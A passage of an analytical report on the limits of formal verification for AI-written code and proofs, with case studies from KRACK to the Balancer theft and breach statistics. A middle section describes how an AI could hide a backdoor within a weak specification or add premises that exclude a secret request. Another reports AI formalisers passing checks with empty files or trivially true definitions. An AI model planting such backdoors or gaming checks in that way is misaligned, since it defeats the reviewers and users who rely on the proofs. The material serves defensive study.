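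A trivial component doesn't always make a theorem empty, though. After AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, a critique argued that the Lean proof was void because it relied on a condition that was always true. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) confirmed that the condition was trivial but rejected the claim that this voided the proof. If Q is always true, "if Q, then P" is equivalent to "P," so adding Q as a premise doesn't weaken the theorem. The final theorem also had no added premise.

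### Verified programs that fail tests

A specification can also require too little of a program's results. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) examines AI-written programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny program can include *postconditions*, which are conditions that must be true when it finishes. In one example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 passes, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

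The group first reproduced another team's method, using Claude Opus 4.7. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of 1,640 attempts. Of the accepted programs, 94.7 percent had no postcondition. Dafny had checked basic properties of these programs, such as whether they would finish, but had proved nothing general about their answers. Only 1.9 percent had a postcondition that referred to the separate specification, and the remaining 3.4 percent had some other postcondition, which might still be meaningful.

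These figures reflect the method more than what AI can do. The example in the method's prompt listed expected results instead of a postcondition. Dafny assumed those results while verifying and tested them only when the program ran. But anyone who saw only the 99.1 percent figure would have badly misjudged what the proofs covered.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. On two sets of problems in the language Rust, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5 percent) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8 percent) failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may have come from the translation into Rust or from the tests themselves, but a developer who skipped testing because the programs were verified would still have released these programs. Of the 1,316 verified programs in the second set that passed the tests,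 only 535 (41 percent) also passed further checks that covered their specifications. A weak specification does no harm while the program is correct, but it won't catch a bug that someone introduces later.

### From ordinary language to a formal statement

Tools that help an AI satisfy a checker can increase the number of wrong statements that the checker accepts. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. A translation counted as faithful if Lean accepted it as well formed and two AI judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10. GPT-5.2 working alone produced 54 well-formed translations, of which 45 were faithful. When it could see Lean's error messages and try again, it produced 203, of which 127 were faithful. The number of well-formed but unfaithful translations rose from 9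 to 76.

When it also had search and drafting tools, the system produced well-formed translations of 87.2 percent of the statements, but only 57.7 percent were faithful by this test. Human reviewers examined all 67 rejected translations and judged 54 wrong.

One of the 54 was about sets of matrices. The textbook states that if a nonempty set contains all products and inverses of its members, it also contains the identity matrix. Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. A set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions in Lean but doesn't contain the identity. This mistake makes the Lean statement false, so nobody could prove it. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are the dangerous ones for a defender.

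Newer models do much better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced well-formed translations of 94.3 and 96.0 percent of the statements, and GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83.3 percent for each model. An AI review of the 54 rejected translations found that only 4 were actually wrong. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, mistranslations of textbook mathematics appear to be quickly becoming less common. Software requirements are harder to translate because they are usually less precise than textbook theorems.

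*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could write correct specifications for programs. For each of 581 problems from programming competitions, the agents had to specify which inputs are allowed and which outputs are correct, using Verus, a verifier for Rust. The researchers ran each specification on hidden examples, including inputs that competitors had written to break one another's programs, and counted it as correct only if it gave the right verdict on all of them.

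Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8 percent of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1 percent. Three models with downloadable weights scored between 21.5 and 25.5 percent, partly because they often wrote specifications that Verus could not process. All six models are several generations old or close to it, so current models would probably score higher.

The paper illustrates the task with binary search, where the program must return the first position that holds the key. For the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and the key 20, that is position 1, counting from 0. A specification that accepts any position holding the key would also allow 3. The earlier specification for array search does this, which is fine for a user who needs any match but wrong for one who needs the first, and a checker cannot determine which the user wants.

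A model may be able to write a program but not specify it correctly. The researchers found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write Python solutions to 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification.

When a proof is about a description of existing software, the description has to match the code. *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, an article from SIGOPS, a society of operating-systems researchers, reports on a benchmark called SysMoBench that tests whether AI models can write such descriptions. The models received the code of eleven systems and had to describe each in TLA+, a formal language that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use to check designs. Nearly all the descriptions had correct syntax. To test whether they matched the code, the researchers recorded real runs of the systems, split them into single steps, and checked whether the description allowed each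 step. The leading models averaged about 46 percent on this test and 41 percent on a test of whether the descriptions satisfied key correctness properties.

The models tended to describe a textbook version of the system. In ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, the servers vote for a leader, and a server's new vote replaces its old one. Claude Sonnet's description kept both votes, so a proof based on it could count votes that the real program had discarded.

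### Proofs from a hostile author

No one directed the AI systems in these studies to make mistakes. A malicious programmer, or an AI trained to plant weaknesses, would look for gaps in the specification. A proof still limits what either could do, because the check does not depend on who wrote the code.

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, explains in *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* how a proof can block attacks that its specification never mentions. The essay is about outsiders attacking a running system. One example is a server that adds positive numbers, where its specification requires only that every output be positive.

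1. Suppose an attacker could send the server an input that let them run any code they liked on it.
2. The attacker could use that code to make the server output zero.
3. This would violate the specification, but the proof shows that no input leads to a violation.
4. Therefore, no input lets an attacker run arbitrary code.

The argument works for any specification that forbids at least one thing the attacker's code could do. Defenders don't have to list the known ways of injecting code or predict new ones, which answers the common complaint that they have to think of every attack in advance.

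The same reasoning applies to a hostile author. If an AI hid a backdoor that gave someone full control of the server, that person could make it output zero, so there could be no valid proof that every output is positive. But the argument rules out only full control. A more limited backdoor could answer one secret request with a stored password encoded as a positive number, and every output would still be positive. Chlipala also mentions a stricter specification that defines the exact sum the server must return for each request, which would leave no room for the password in the output.

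Some programs, such as those that generate encryption keys, have to be able to return many different numbers. If the specification for a key generator requires only a 256-bit number, a hostile author could satisfy it with a program whose keys they can predict. To prevent this, the specification must also cover where the randomness comes from.

Protection against a hostile author therefore depends first on who controls the specification. An article in ACM Queue proposes requiring AI agents to produce formal proofs, partly because malicious users can manipulate an agent's instructions. If the agent also wrote the specification, it could add a premise that excluded the secret request and its proof would still be valid, so someone else has to write or review the specification.

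The proofs of separate components must also fit together. Suppose one proof shows that a parser passes on texts of at most 15 bytes, and another shows that the copying code is safe for texts of at most 12. Both proofs are valid, but a 14-byte text would overflow the slot it is copied into. *End-to-end verification* proves a property of the whole system, so the proof would fail where these two parts meet. Chlipala's *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* argues that verifying more of a system lowers the risk of specification mistakes. People then have to trust only the outermost specification, because a harmful mistake in an internal one would make the full proof fail. Chlipala acknowledges that the outermost specification can still omit something important, such as secrets that leak through timing.

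Finally, the checker must be *sound*, meaning it never accepts an invalid proof. Lean and the BCF checker both failed this test in 2026. An AI model helped find one of Lean's faults, so a hostile author could use AI to search for others.

As a defense, Lean users can recheck proofs with separately written checkers, such as nanoda and Lean4Lean, besides comparator. A false proof would then have to exploit a fault in each one. When developers fix a checker, users can also rerun old proofs through it to find any that no longer pass. Neither step helps if the specification is wrong, because every checker would be checking the proof against the same wrong statement.

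### Catching a wrong specification

The simplest remedy is to keep AI from writing the statement, as Anthropic and Theorem did with their automatically generated no-crash theorems. That option isn't available for properties such as secrecy, which differ from program to program.

For such properties, people can test a specification much as they test a program. Vempaty and colleagues used Post2Exe, which turns a postcondition into a runnable check and tries it on both right and wrong answers. When Agarwal and colleagues used only examples that a specification should accept, GPT-5.3-Codex appeared to succeed on 77 percent of problems, but adding examples that the specification should reject lowered this to 58 percent. Google DeepMind applied the same idea to Signal by putting two old bugs back and checking that its specification exposed them.

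Other checks test for empty statements. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes one that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the premises probably contradict each other. This should catch the statement about 3^x = 5, since anything can be proved from its premise. The developers added the check after a translation passed an automatic comparison with the original text even though its premises could not all be true. For access rules, requiring each clause to apply to at least one request is enough, and would have caught all 12 empty clauses with no extra overhead. Neither check would catch "for every `len` up to 12," because that premise can be true and the proof uses the conclusion.

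Adding automatic checks one after another has limits, because each new check can stop one kind of failure and still let another through. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a system that used AI to state published theorems in Lean. In the first run, all five files were empty, and they passed because an empty file contains no errors. When the developers required some content, the AI defined a mathematical concept simply as "true." After another fix, it wrote a correct definition but left out the theorem. A later file stated only half of the theorem.

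There is good evidence for testing a formal description against the program it describes. Specula, an AI agent from the team behind SysMoBench, now gets full marks on the benchmark's current tasks for matching the code and for correctness properties. *Specula* (2026) reports that the agent found 249 bugs in real systems and that its developers reproduced all of them in the actual code. They had reported 89 of the bugs, and maintainers had confirmed 68 of those. This method covers only what the program does during the recorded runs. In one SysMoBench test, the program never performed a certain locking operation, so the test could not show whether the description of that operation was right.

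AI judges are cheaper but less reliable. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues also point out that as AI improves and writes fewer wrong statements, a larger share of a judge's warnings will be false. Suppose a judge misses 10 percent of wrong statements and wrongly flags 10 percent of correct ones. If 300 of 1,000 statements are wrong, it flags 270 of them along with 70 correct ones, so 79 percent of its warnings are real. If only 10 are wrong, it flags 9 of them along with 99 correct ones, so only 8 percent of its warnings are real. Reviewers may then stop taking the warnings seriously.

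That leaves human review, which is slow and fallible. For *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), four experts spent about eight person-months comparing mathematical texts with their formal versions and marking the differences. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed on only 70 to 75 percent of a set of disputed translations. A majority of reviewers had approved 12 of these translations, but checks in Lean confirmed that at least two were wrong.

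Short statements, like that of Rousseau's factoring theorem, are more practical to review, provided that reviewers already understand the definitions they use. A specification for a real system is usually much longer, and a hostile author would try to make its gaps hard to notice. None of these studies tested whether reviewers can find a deliberately hidden gap.

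## Cases in which a flaw lay outside the proof

A proof about a real system always leaves out some part of the system, called an *unmodeled layer*. One example is the interface code where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs in the verified distributed systems they studied. Five other cases, ranging from Wi-Fi to a cryptocurrency exchange, are documented well enough to trace how a flaw in such a layer caused trouble and whether anyone later extended the proof to cover that layer.

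### A Wi-Fi key that devices installed twice

The WPA2 protocol encrypts Wi-Fi traffic. A device and an access point, such as a home router, first agree on a key by exchanging four messages, called the *four-way handshake*. An encryption scheme then uses the key to protect their traffic. In 2005, researchers published a proof that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with or replays the messages. Other researchers had proved the encryption scheme secure, as long as a device never uses the same packet number twice with the same key.

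The scheme uses the key and the packet number to generate a stream of random-looking bits, *K*. It encrypts a message *P* by flipping each bit of *P* where *K* has a 1, which is written *P* ⊕ *K*. If a device encrypts two messages with the same *K*, an eavesdropper can combine the results and *K* cancels out:

(*P*₁ ⊕ *K*) ⊕ (*P*₂ ⊕ *K*) = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂

An eavesdropper who can guess one of the messages can then work out the other.

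Packet numbers start at 0 and go up by one with each packet, so they shouldn't repeat. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found an attack, called KRACK (key reinstallation attack), that makes them repeat.

1. The attacker relays the handshake between the device and the access point. After the third message, the device installs the key, sets its packet number to 0 and sends the fourth message.
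2. The attacker blocks the fourth message. The device, which thinks the handshake is over, starts sending encrypted data.
3. The access point has received no reply, so it sends the third message again, and the attacker passes it on.
4. The device installs the same key again and resets its packet number to 0. Its next packets reuse numbers that it has already used.

The attacker can read traffic this way without learning the key, so the 2005 result about the key's secrecy still held. In the Cryptography Engineering post *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green observes that people had studied the handshake and the encryption closely, but apparently nobody had studied the two together. Android 6 devices had a worse problem, because the repeated message made them install a key consisting entirely of zeros.

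*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) identifies three simplifications in the 2005 proof, any one of which would have hidden the attack. The proof didn't consider the encryption, left out nearly all the counters, and treated the handshake as a fixed sequence without the repeated messages the standard allows.

The best-documented harm is the cost of repair, which Green guessed at tens of millions of dollars. The first repairs didn't work either. Vanhoef and Piessens had argued only informally for their proposed fix, and IEEE, the standards body, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the two researchers bypassed both fixes.

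Cremers and colleagues then built a model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks, and proved that two of the proposed patches together keep the keys secret. Once they had built the model, an automatic prover did nearly all of the roughly 70 steps in about two hours. The proof covers the design of the protocol but not the products that use it, so it does not cover Kr00k, a flaw that made some Wi-Fi chips keep sending encrypted data after a device had disconnected.

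### Spectre and the seL4 kernel

The seL4 proofs show that the kernel stops programs from reading one another's memory without permission. But Spectre gets around this protection through timing, because programs share the processor's cache. A spy program can fill the cache with its own data, let another program run, and then measure how long it takes to read its data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the other program used, and which parts it used may depend on a secret.

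Spectre didn't contradict anything the seL4 team had proved, and the team already knew that its proofs didn't cover timing. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) states that the kernel's confidentiality proofs explicitly exclude timing. The proofs assume that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak, but seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says of this assumption, "We know this not to be the case." A customer who knew only that the kernel was "verified" could still have been badly surprised by Spectre.

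Proving that a kernel prevents such leaks looks hopeless at first, because manufacturers don't publish exactly how long each instruction takes. Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, found a way around this. Suppose the time a program's next step takes is

*t* = *f*(*s*)

where *s* is all the hidden processor state that affects the program's speed. Nobody needs to know the function *f*. If nothing that other programs do can change *s*, then *t* can't reveal anything about them.

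To do this, the kernel gives each program its own part of the large caches and clears the small ones whenever it switches between programs. Clearing takes longer if the last program changed more data, and that difference in timing would leak information, so the kernel waits until a fixed time before it starts the next program. Heiser and his co-authors call this *time protection*.

Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that the x86 and Arm processors the group tested had no way to clear some of their hidden state, so the seL4 kernel couldn't close every leak. The group has since worked with ETH Zürich on a RISC-V processor that has the missing features.

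The proof has taken longer. In *Where are we with Time Protection?*, a talk from September, Sison (2026) explains that the first approach broke the existing proofs in so many places that more than 685 still needed repair after the team had fixed others. The team switched to a different approach, and that proof is still in progress more than eight years after Spectre became public. When it is finished, it won't cover leaks through power use, heat or sound. Sison doesn't report any theft from a system that runs seL4.

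### The runtime beneath a verified program

Claude found an overflow in the Lean runtime used by lean-zip, a verified compression library. The library's main theorem assumes that the runtime works. When a program made the largest possible request, the runtime allocated only 23 bytes and then tried to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them.

An attacker could reach this flaw through lean-zip's unverified archive reader, which passed the size listed in a file straight to the runtime. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* points out that the ordinary `unzip` program first compares the listed size with the actual size of the file. A proof that lean-zip's reader did the same would have protected lean-zip, although other Lean programs would still have run on the flawed runtime.

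The experiment harmed nobody, and the developers fixed the runtime within days. According to Lean (2026), version 4.29.1 stops with an out-of-memory error when such a sum overflows. This run-time check doesn't extend the proof, and an attacker who can trigger it can still crash the program. Proofs about compiled programs, like those by Anthropic and Theorem, would treat such a runtime as part of the program, so they wouldn't have to assume it works.

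Lean's proof checker is another part of the trusted base, and it failed three months later. On July 25, 2026, someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Openwall (2026) reports that both Lean's core and the separately written checker nanoda accepted it. Three days later, a programmer traced the false proof to a bug in Lean's core. Using a second checker is still sensible, even though it didn't help in this case.

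### Verified cryptography with unverified parts

Signal's defense against future quantum computers uses code from libcrux, a cryptography library. The library's developers at the company Cryspen have proved that many of its core modules compute the right results and don't crash. They had not verified the code that adapts the library to different processors, and that code contained one of the library's flaws.

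The flaw affected SHA-3, a function that turns data into a short fingerprint. On processors without special instructions for SHA-3, libcrux used a substitute written in ordinary code. This substitute passed on the wrong values, so the fingerprints were wrong. Two devices have to compute the same fingerprints to agree on a key, so a phone that used the substitute could fail to connect to one that didn't. Bhargavan, who wrote the faulty code, explains that the modern Arm machines used for testing never ran it. Symbolic Software (2026) complained that the developers fixed the flaw without warning users.

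Kobeissi describes another bug in unverified code, which caused real decryption failures in Signal. Such a failure stops messages from getting through but doesn't by itself reveal them. A third flaw could have been more serious, because a counter could overflow and make the software reuse a number with the same key, which is the mistake that KRACK forces. The verified part had problems too, as the specification for one encryption standard contained a wrong constant and left out a step of the calculation.

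The code that is proved correct may also differ from the code that runs. Cryspen's programmers write in Rust, and a tool called hax translates the code into F*, the language of the proofs. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies three kinds of difference between the Rust code and its translation. If a translation is wrong, a proof about it can be valid even though the program people run behaves differently.

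In response, the developers now require every change to the code to pass verification again, and Cryspen promises in its *Security Policy* to publish an advisory for any release that fixes bugs, starting in February 2026. VulnCheck's August vulnerability record, *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (2026), lists further fixes, including one for a missing check on the length of secret keys. Bhargavan also warns that a compiler can make running time depend on a secret even when the code was written to prevent this, and the developers have no proof that rules it out.

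### An exchange that lost over $100 million

Balancer is a cryptocurrency exchange that consists of smart contracts. Customers trade against pools of tokens, and people who put tokens into a pool receive shares in it. Certora, a company that sells verification, examined one type of pool in 2022 and proved two main properties:

- The shares that users hold never add up to more than the total number of shares.
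- Nobody can create new shares unless the pool's assets increase.

On November 3, 2025, thieves robbed these pools by exploiting a rounding error. Before each trade, the contract converted the amount a customer wanted into a standard unit and rounded the result down. Suppose a customer asks for 9 tokens, each worth 1.1 standard units. The total is 9.9 units, but the contract rounds it down to 9 and charges about 9 percent too little. On a trade of a billion tokens, the error would still be less than one unit, which is negligible. The code included the comment "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal."

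The thieves made the rounding error matter by nearly emptying the pools first. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that Balancer let customers pay with pool shares they didn't yet own, as long as they settled the debt at the end. The thieves used borrowed shares to take out most of a pool's tokens, then made trades so small that the rounding error was a large part of each one. This reduced the value of the pool's shares, so the thieves could buy back the ones they owed cheaply and keep the difference.

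Neither of the proved properties limits what a customer can gain from a series of trades, so a theft like this can satisfy both. Certora says two other properties would have ruled it out: that trading a token for another and back never yields a profit, and that no operation lowers the value of a share. But Certora had also simplified the pool's arithmetic to make the proofs easier, and such simplifications can hide small rounding errors, so the right property might not have been enough without the exact arithmetic.

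People had come close to finding the flaw earlier. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) says the company reported the same rounding problem in a related type of pool in 2021 but couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit it. When the company reviewed the pools that were later robbed, the library containing the arithmetic was out of scope. After the theft began, Certora identified the cause in less than three hours.

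Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) put the loss at more than $120 million, while BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) gives more than $125 million, of which about $45 million was reportedly recovered. The newer version of Balancer didn't have the flaw, because its developers had explicitly set the rounding direction for every calculation. Certora has proved that trading back and forth makes no profit in this version, but only for simplified pools. The real contract is still too complex for Certora's prover, so the developers use tests for the rest.

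### Where each flaw was

All five cases involve flaws in software, hardware or specifications. Attackers can also succeed without exploiting such flaws, by stealing a key or deceiving the person who holds it. In April 2026, a thief took $292 million from the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO by compromising the one outside signer whose approval released the funds. According to Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026), the contract did what its designers intended, so a proof of its code would not have prevented the theft.

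The table puts this theft and the five cases into six layers. Some cases belong in more than one.

| Layer | Cases | Reported harm | Can a proof cover the layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Balancer's missing rule about trades; errors in a libcrux specification | Over $100 million stolen from Balancer | It can cover each rule someone states, but can't show that the list is complete |
| Code left out of the proof | libcrux's code for different processors; lean-zip's archive reader | Failed decryption in Signal | Yes |
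| Compiler, runtime and proof tools | Lean's runtime and proof checker | None | Yes, though some checker must still be trusted |
| Hardware | Spectre and seL4 | None reported for seL4 | Partly |
| Other components | WPA2's handshake and encryption | Cost of repairs | Yes, with a proof about both together |
| Keys and people | KelpDAO's signer | $292 million stolen | Only the consequences of a theft or mistake |

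### Can the model always be extended?

Defenders can reasonably reply that each such failure shows what to add to the model, so the uncovered area shrinks. In a 2021 discussion on the seL4 mailing list (archived at The Mail Archive), someone asked Gerwin Klein, one of the kernel's verifiers, how to deal with hidden hardware state that no model describes. He replied that the formal answer is "always a more detailed model." Klein also regarded the search for new hardware attacks as a way to test the model, so a discovery like Spectre helps the people writing the proofs.

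Extending the proof to cover the flaw has worked several times. CompCert's developers verified the front end after Csmith found bugs in it. The seL4 team used to trust the compiler, but on some processors it now uses automatic tools to check the compiled kernel against the C code. An extension can also cover much more than the attack that prompted it. Cremers and colleagues proved that the patched WPA2 design resists a class of attacks, including ones nobody has tried.

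The remaining gaps also become easier to examine. The seL4 project lists what its proofs assume, including the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) adds that writing a specification forces engineers to name everything the system trusts. Runtime Verification sells this service, but the point is sound. If KelpDAO's engineers had tried to prove that no single compromised signer could release the funds, the attempt would have failed immediately because one signer could.

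The reply holds better at some layers than at others. It holds well for software, including compilers and runtimes, because a program's rules are exact and can be written down. The main obstacle is labor, which AI is reducing. Flaws between components, like the one in WPA2, are harder to handle because the number of possible interactions grows quickly. The proof by Cremers and colleagues shows that the problem can still be manageable, even for a protocol whose standard runs to more than 3,000 pages.

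This approach applies only partly to hardware. The function *f* in the time-protection argument can stay unknown, but someone has to list everything that *s* contains, and only the manufacturer can know the full list. Sison gives an example from existing processors, where the kernel can try to clear a shared cache by loading other data into it. To prove that this works, the team would need to know how the cache chooses which data to discard, which the manufacturer keeps secret. In tests, the method still leaked information. Modeling each feature separately may also not be enough. Cheang, Rasmussen and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Formal Approach to Secure Speculation* that combined hardware leaks can reveal more than the sum of what each reveals alone.

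Even a complete description of a chip's design wouldn't prove that a particular chip matches it. Chips can have manufacturing defects, and cosmic rays can change a bit in memory. The seL4 paper says that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people have to check them by other means.

Specifications are a harder problem for the reply, because no proof can show that people have stated everything they care about. Certora's two extra properties would have stopped the theft from Balancer, but Certora identified them only afterward. Chlipala's argument helps with attacks that take over a whole program, which almost any specification rules out, but not with attacks that use the program's ordinary functions, as the theft from Balancer did. Keles also doubts that software close to the user has any single notion of correctness, and compares a user interface to a car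 seat, for which no formula exists.

A model can include people as parts that may fail, even though they can't be proved reliable. Suppose an exchange's funds are exposed if its only signer is compromised, and the chance of that is 5 percent in a given year. If the contract instead requires two signers, each with the same 5 percent risk, and the two fail independently, the chance falls to 0.25 percent. A proof can establish that the contract requires both signers, but not that the 5 percent figure is right or that the two fail independently, since one phishing campaign could compromise both.

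The time it takes to find a gap and extend a proof also weakens the reply. Researchers published KRACK twelve years after the 2005 proof about WPA2, and the extended proof took another three. Until someone extends the model, the outcome depends on who discovers the gap first. Researchers discovered KRACK, Spectre and the flaws in Lean and libcrux, so defenders could start on repairs. At Balancer, thieves exploited the flaw first. Attackers also adapt as defenses improve. Trail of Bits says that thieves turned to obscure arithmetic errors in cryptocurrency contracts as easier methods became scarce.

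### What case reports leave out

If a proof is sound and its assumptions hold, any remaining flaw must lie outside what it covers. One would therefore expect to keep finding flaws outside the proof whether proofs prevent nearly all attacks or hardly any. The cases are useful for deciding which layers to examine, but not for measuring how much protection a proof gives.

Measuring that would require knowing how many attacks the proofs prevented. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on a verified program and 10 succeed by going around the proof. If 500 would have succeeded against an unverified version, the proof prevented 490 break-ins, but if only 12 would have, it prevented 2. The published reports would be the same either way, because they would describe the 10 successes, and an attacker who studies a verified program, finds nothing and moves on leaves no record.

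The selection of cases is also uneven. Researchers have a particular reason to look for flaws in famous verified systems, because finding one attracts attention and finding another bug in ordinary software rarely does. Failures that cost money are also more likely to become public than flaws that someone quietly fixed. Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) reports that the company's prover found bugs in Balancer's contracts during the same project that missed the rounding error. Nobody knows whether thieves would have found those bugs, or how much they could have stolen.

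## What records of intrusions and losses show

Proofs about code can stop only break-ins that depend on a flaw in the code, and most recorded break-ins begin some other way. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches, mostly between October 2024 and November 2025. Verizon, a telecommunications company, gathers cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. It counts an incident as a breach only when someone unauthorized has definitely obtained data. *M-Trends 2026* draws on break-ins that Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, investigated in 2025.

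| How the intruder first got in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 31% | 32% |
| Stolen credentials, such as passwords | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing | 16% | 6% by email, 11% by voice |
| Pretexting (winning trust with an invented story) | 6% | not listed separately |

In Verizon's data, the share of exploited vulnerabilities rose from 20 percent a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, while the share of stolen credentials fell from 22 percent, according to Passwork, a password-management company. Mandiant also saw stolen credentials decline, from 16 percent in 2024. Healey and Jain's framework counts a shift from stolen passwords to harder methods as a good sign. But exploiting software may have become easier, in which case the same figures would be bad news.

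These percentages depend on what each report counts. Verizon's leave out breaches caused by staff mistakes or by insiders misusing their access. With those included, about 28 percent of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability. Mandiant counts an exploit only if the flaw is listed in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, which excludes most flaws in software that companies write for themselves. In another 10 percent of Mandiant's cases, the intruder used access that a different attacker had already gained, and some of those earlier break-ins probably relied on a software flaw too.

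The share attributed to exploits also varies a lot between victims. Verizon puts it at 38 percent for manufacturers and 20 percent for healthcare. SecurityWeek reports that exploits accounted for 6 percent of the attacks on cloud services that Mandiant investigated, while voice phishing, the most common method, accounted for 23 percent.

Both datasets end before Claude Mythos Preview and its successors made exploits much easier to write. Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. If attackers have since exploited software flaws more often, proofs could now prevent a larger share of break-ins than these figures imply.

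### An upper limit on the benefit

Let *s* be the share of breaches that begin with a software flaw, and *c* the fraction of those flaws that proofs would remove. If nothing else changes, proofs prevent at most

*s* × *c*

of all breaches. Displacement lowers this. If a fraction *r* of the blocked attackers get in by another route, the share prevented is *s* × *c* × (1 − *r*).

Verizon's *s* is 31 percent, so perfect proofs for all software would have prevented 31 percent of the breaches in its sample. This is close to ARIA's estimate that attacks on running code account for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks, though shares of breaches and shares of cost are not directly comparable.

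A realistic *c* is much lower, because the proofs that AI can now produce in bulk mostly rule out crashes and memory errors. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), who track attacks for Google, found in *Look What You Made Us Patch* that memory errors made up about 35 percent of the flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before a patch was available. If that figure held for all breaches that begin with a flaw, removing every memory error would prevent 0.31 × 0.35, or 11 percent, of breaches. If half of the blocked attackers found another way in, that would fall to 5 percent. For cloud services, where *s* is 6 percent, it would be 2 percent even if no blocked attacker found another way in.

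The 11 percent is probably too high, because a few flaws account for many break-ins and the ones attackers used most weren't memory errors. The three flaws that Mandiant encountered most often in 2025 were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. SAP's program let strangers upload files without permission, Oracle's failed to check who was making a request, and Microsoft's SharePoint turned untrusted data into live objects. Proving that these programs never crash would not have revealed any of the three flaws.

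A stronger theorem could have covered these flaws. Each one, alone or combined with others, let attackers run their own code on the server, and Chlipala's argument shows that proving almost any property of the whole server would have ruled that out. But these programs are enormous, and nobody has verified anything like them.

The product *s* × *c* is too low in one respect, because it counts only the intruder's first step. Someone who gets in with a stolen password may still need a software flaw to take over more machines. A verified component can block that second step, as seL4 did when the HACMS attackers started with control of the Linux partition. A break-in contained this way would still appear in the statistics if the intruder obtained any data, but the damage could be far smaller.

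### Android's shift to Rust

Android provides the best record of what happens when developers remove a whole class of flaw. Google's engineers used to write most of its low-level code in C and C++, which leave memory management to the programmer. They now write much of the new code in Rust, whose compiler rejects most programs that could misuse memory. This check amounts to a limited proof that covers one class of flaw, and developers don't have to write a specification to get it.

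In 2019, memory errors made up more than 70 percent of Android's vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that the share fell below 20 percent for the first time in 2025. Google did this by concentrating on new and actively changing code rather than rewriting all the old code. By then, its own developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++.

The share of memory errors could also fall because other kinds of flaw became more common. Suppose a system starts with 75 memory errors and 25 other flaws. The memory share drops to 19 percent if memory errors fall to 6 and the other flaws stay at 25, or if memory errors fall only to 24 and the other flaws rise to 100. The number of memory errors per million lines of code is therefore better evidence. Android has about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory vulnerability, or 0.2 per million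 lines. Its C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million.

One flaw is a tiny sample, but even if the expected number were five, the density would be a thousandth of the older code's. People have had less time to search the newer code, which favors Rust somewhat but can hardly explain a difference this large.

The one flaw was a buffer overflow in an image library, and Google caught it before release. It was in code marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the compiler can't check. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is marked this way. Android's memory allocator, which places guard pages around large blocks of memory, would have turned the overflow into a crash that attackers couldn't exploit. The flaw resembles those found at the edges of proofs, except that a second defense protected the unchecked code.

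Rust also saved Google work. Reviewers spent about 25 percent less time on changes written in Rust than on those in C++, and developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Such savings give companies a reason to adopt a defense even if they care little about security. Full proofs don't yet offer similar savings.

### Did attackers move?

Safer code doesn't necessarily reduce successful attacks on phones. Charrier and colleagues counted 17 flaws in mobile systems in 2023, 9 in 2024 and 15 in 2025 that attackers exploited before a patch existed. These figures cover all phones, not just Android, and count flaws rather than attacks. Several attacks discovered in 2025 combined three or more flaws because manufacturers had added barriers that a single flaw could not defeat. If attackers need three flaws where one used to be enough, the count can rise even as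 attacks become rarer and more expensive. Researchers also recovered more complete sets of flaws in 2025 than before, which raised the count further.

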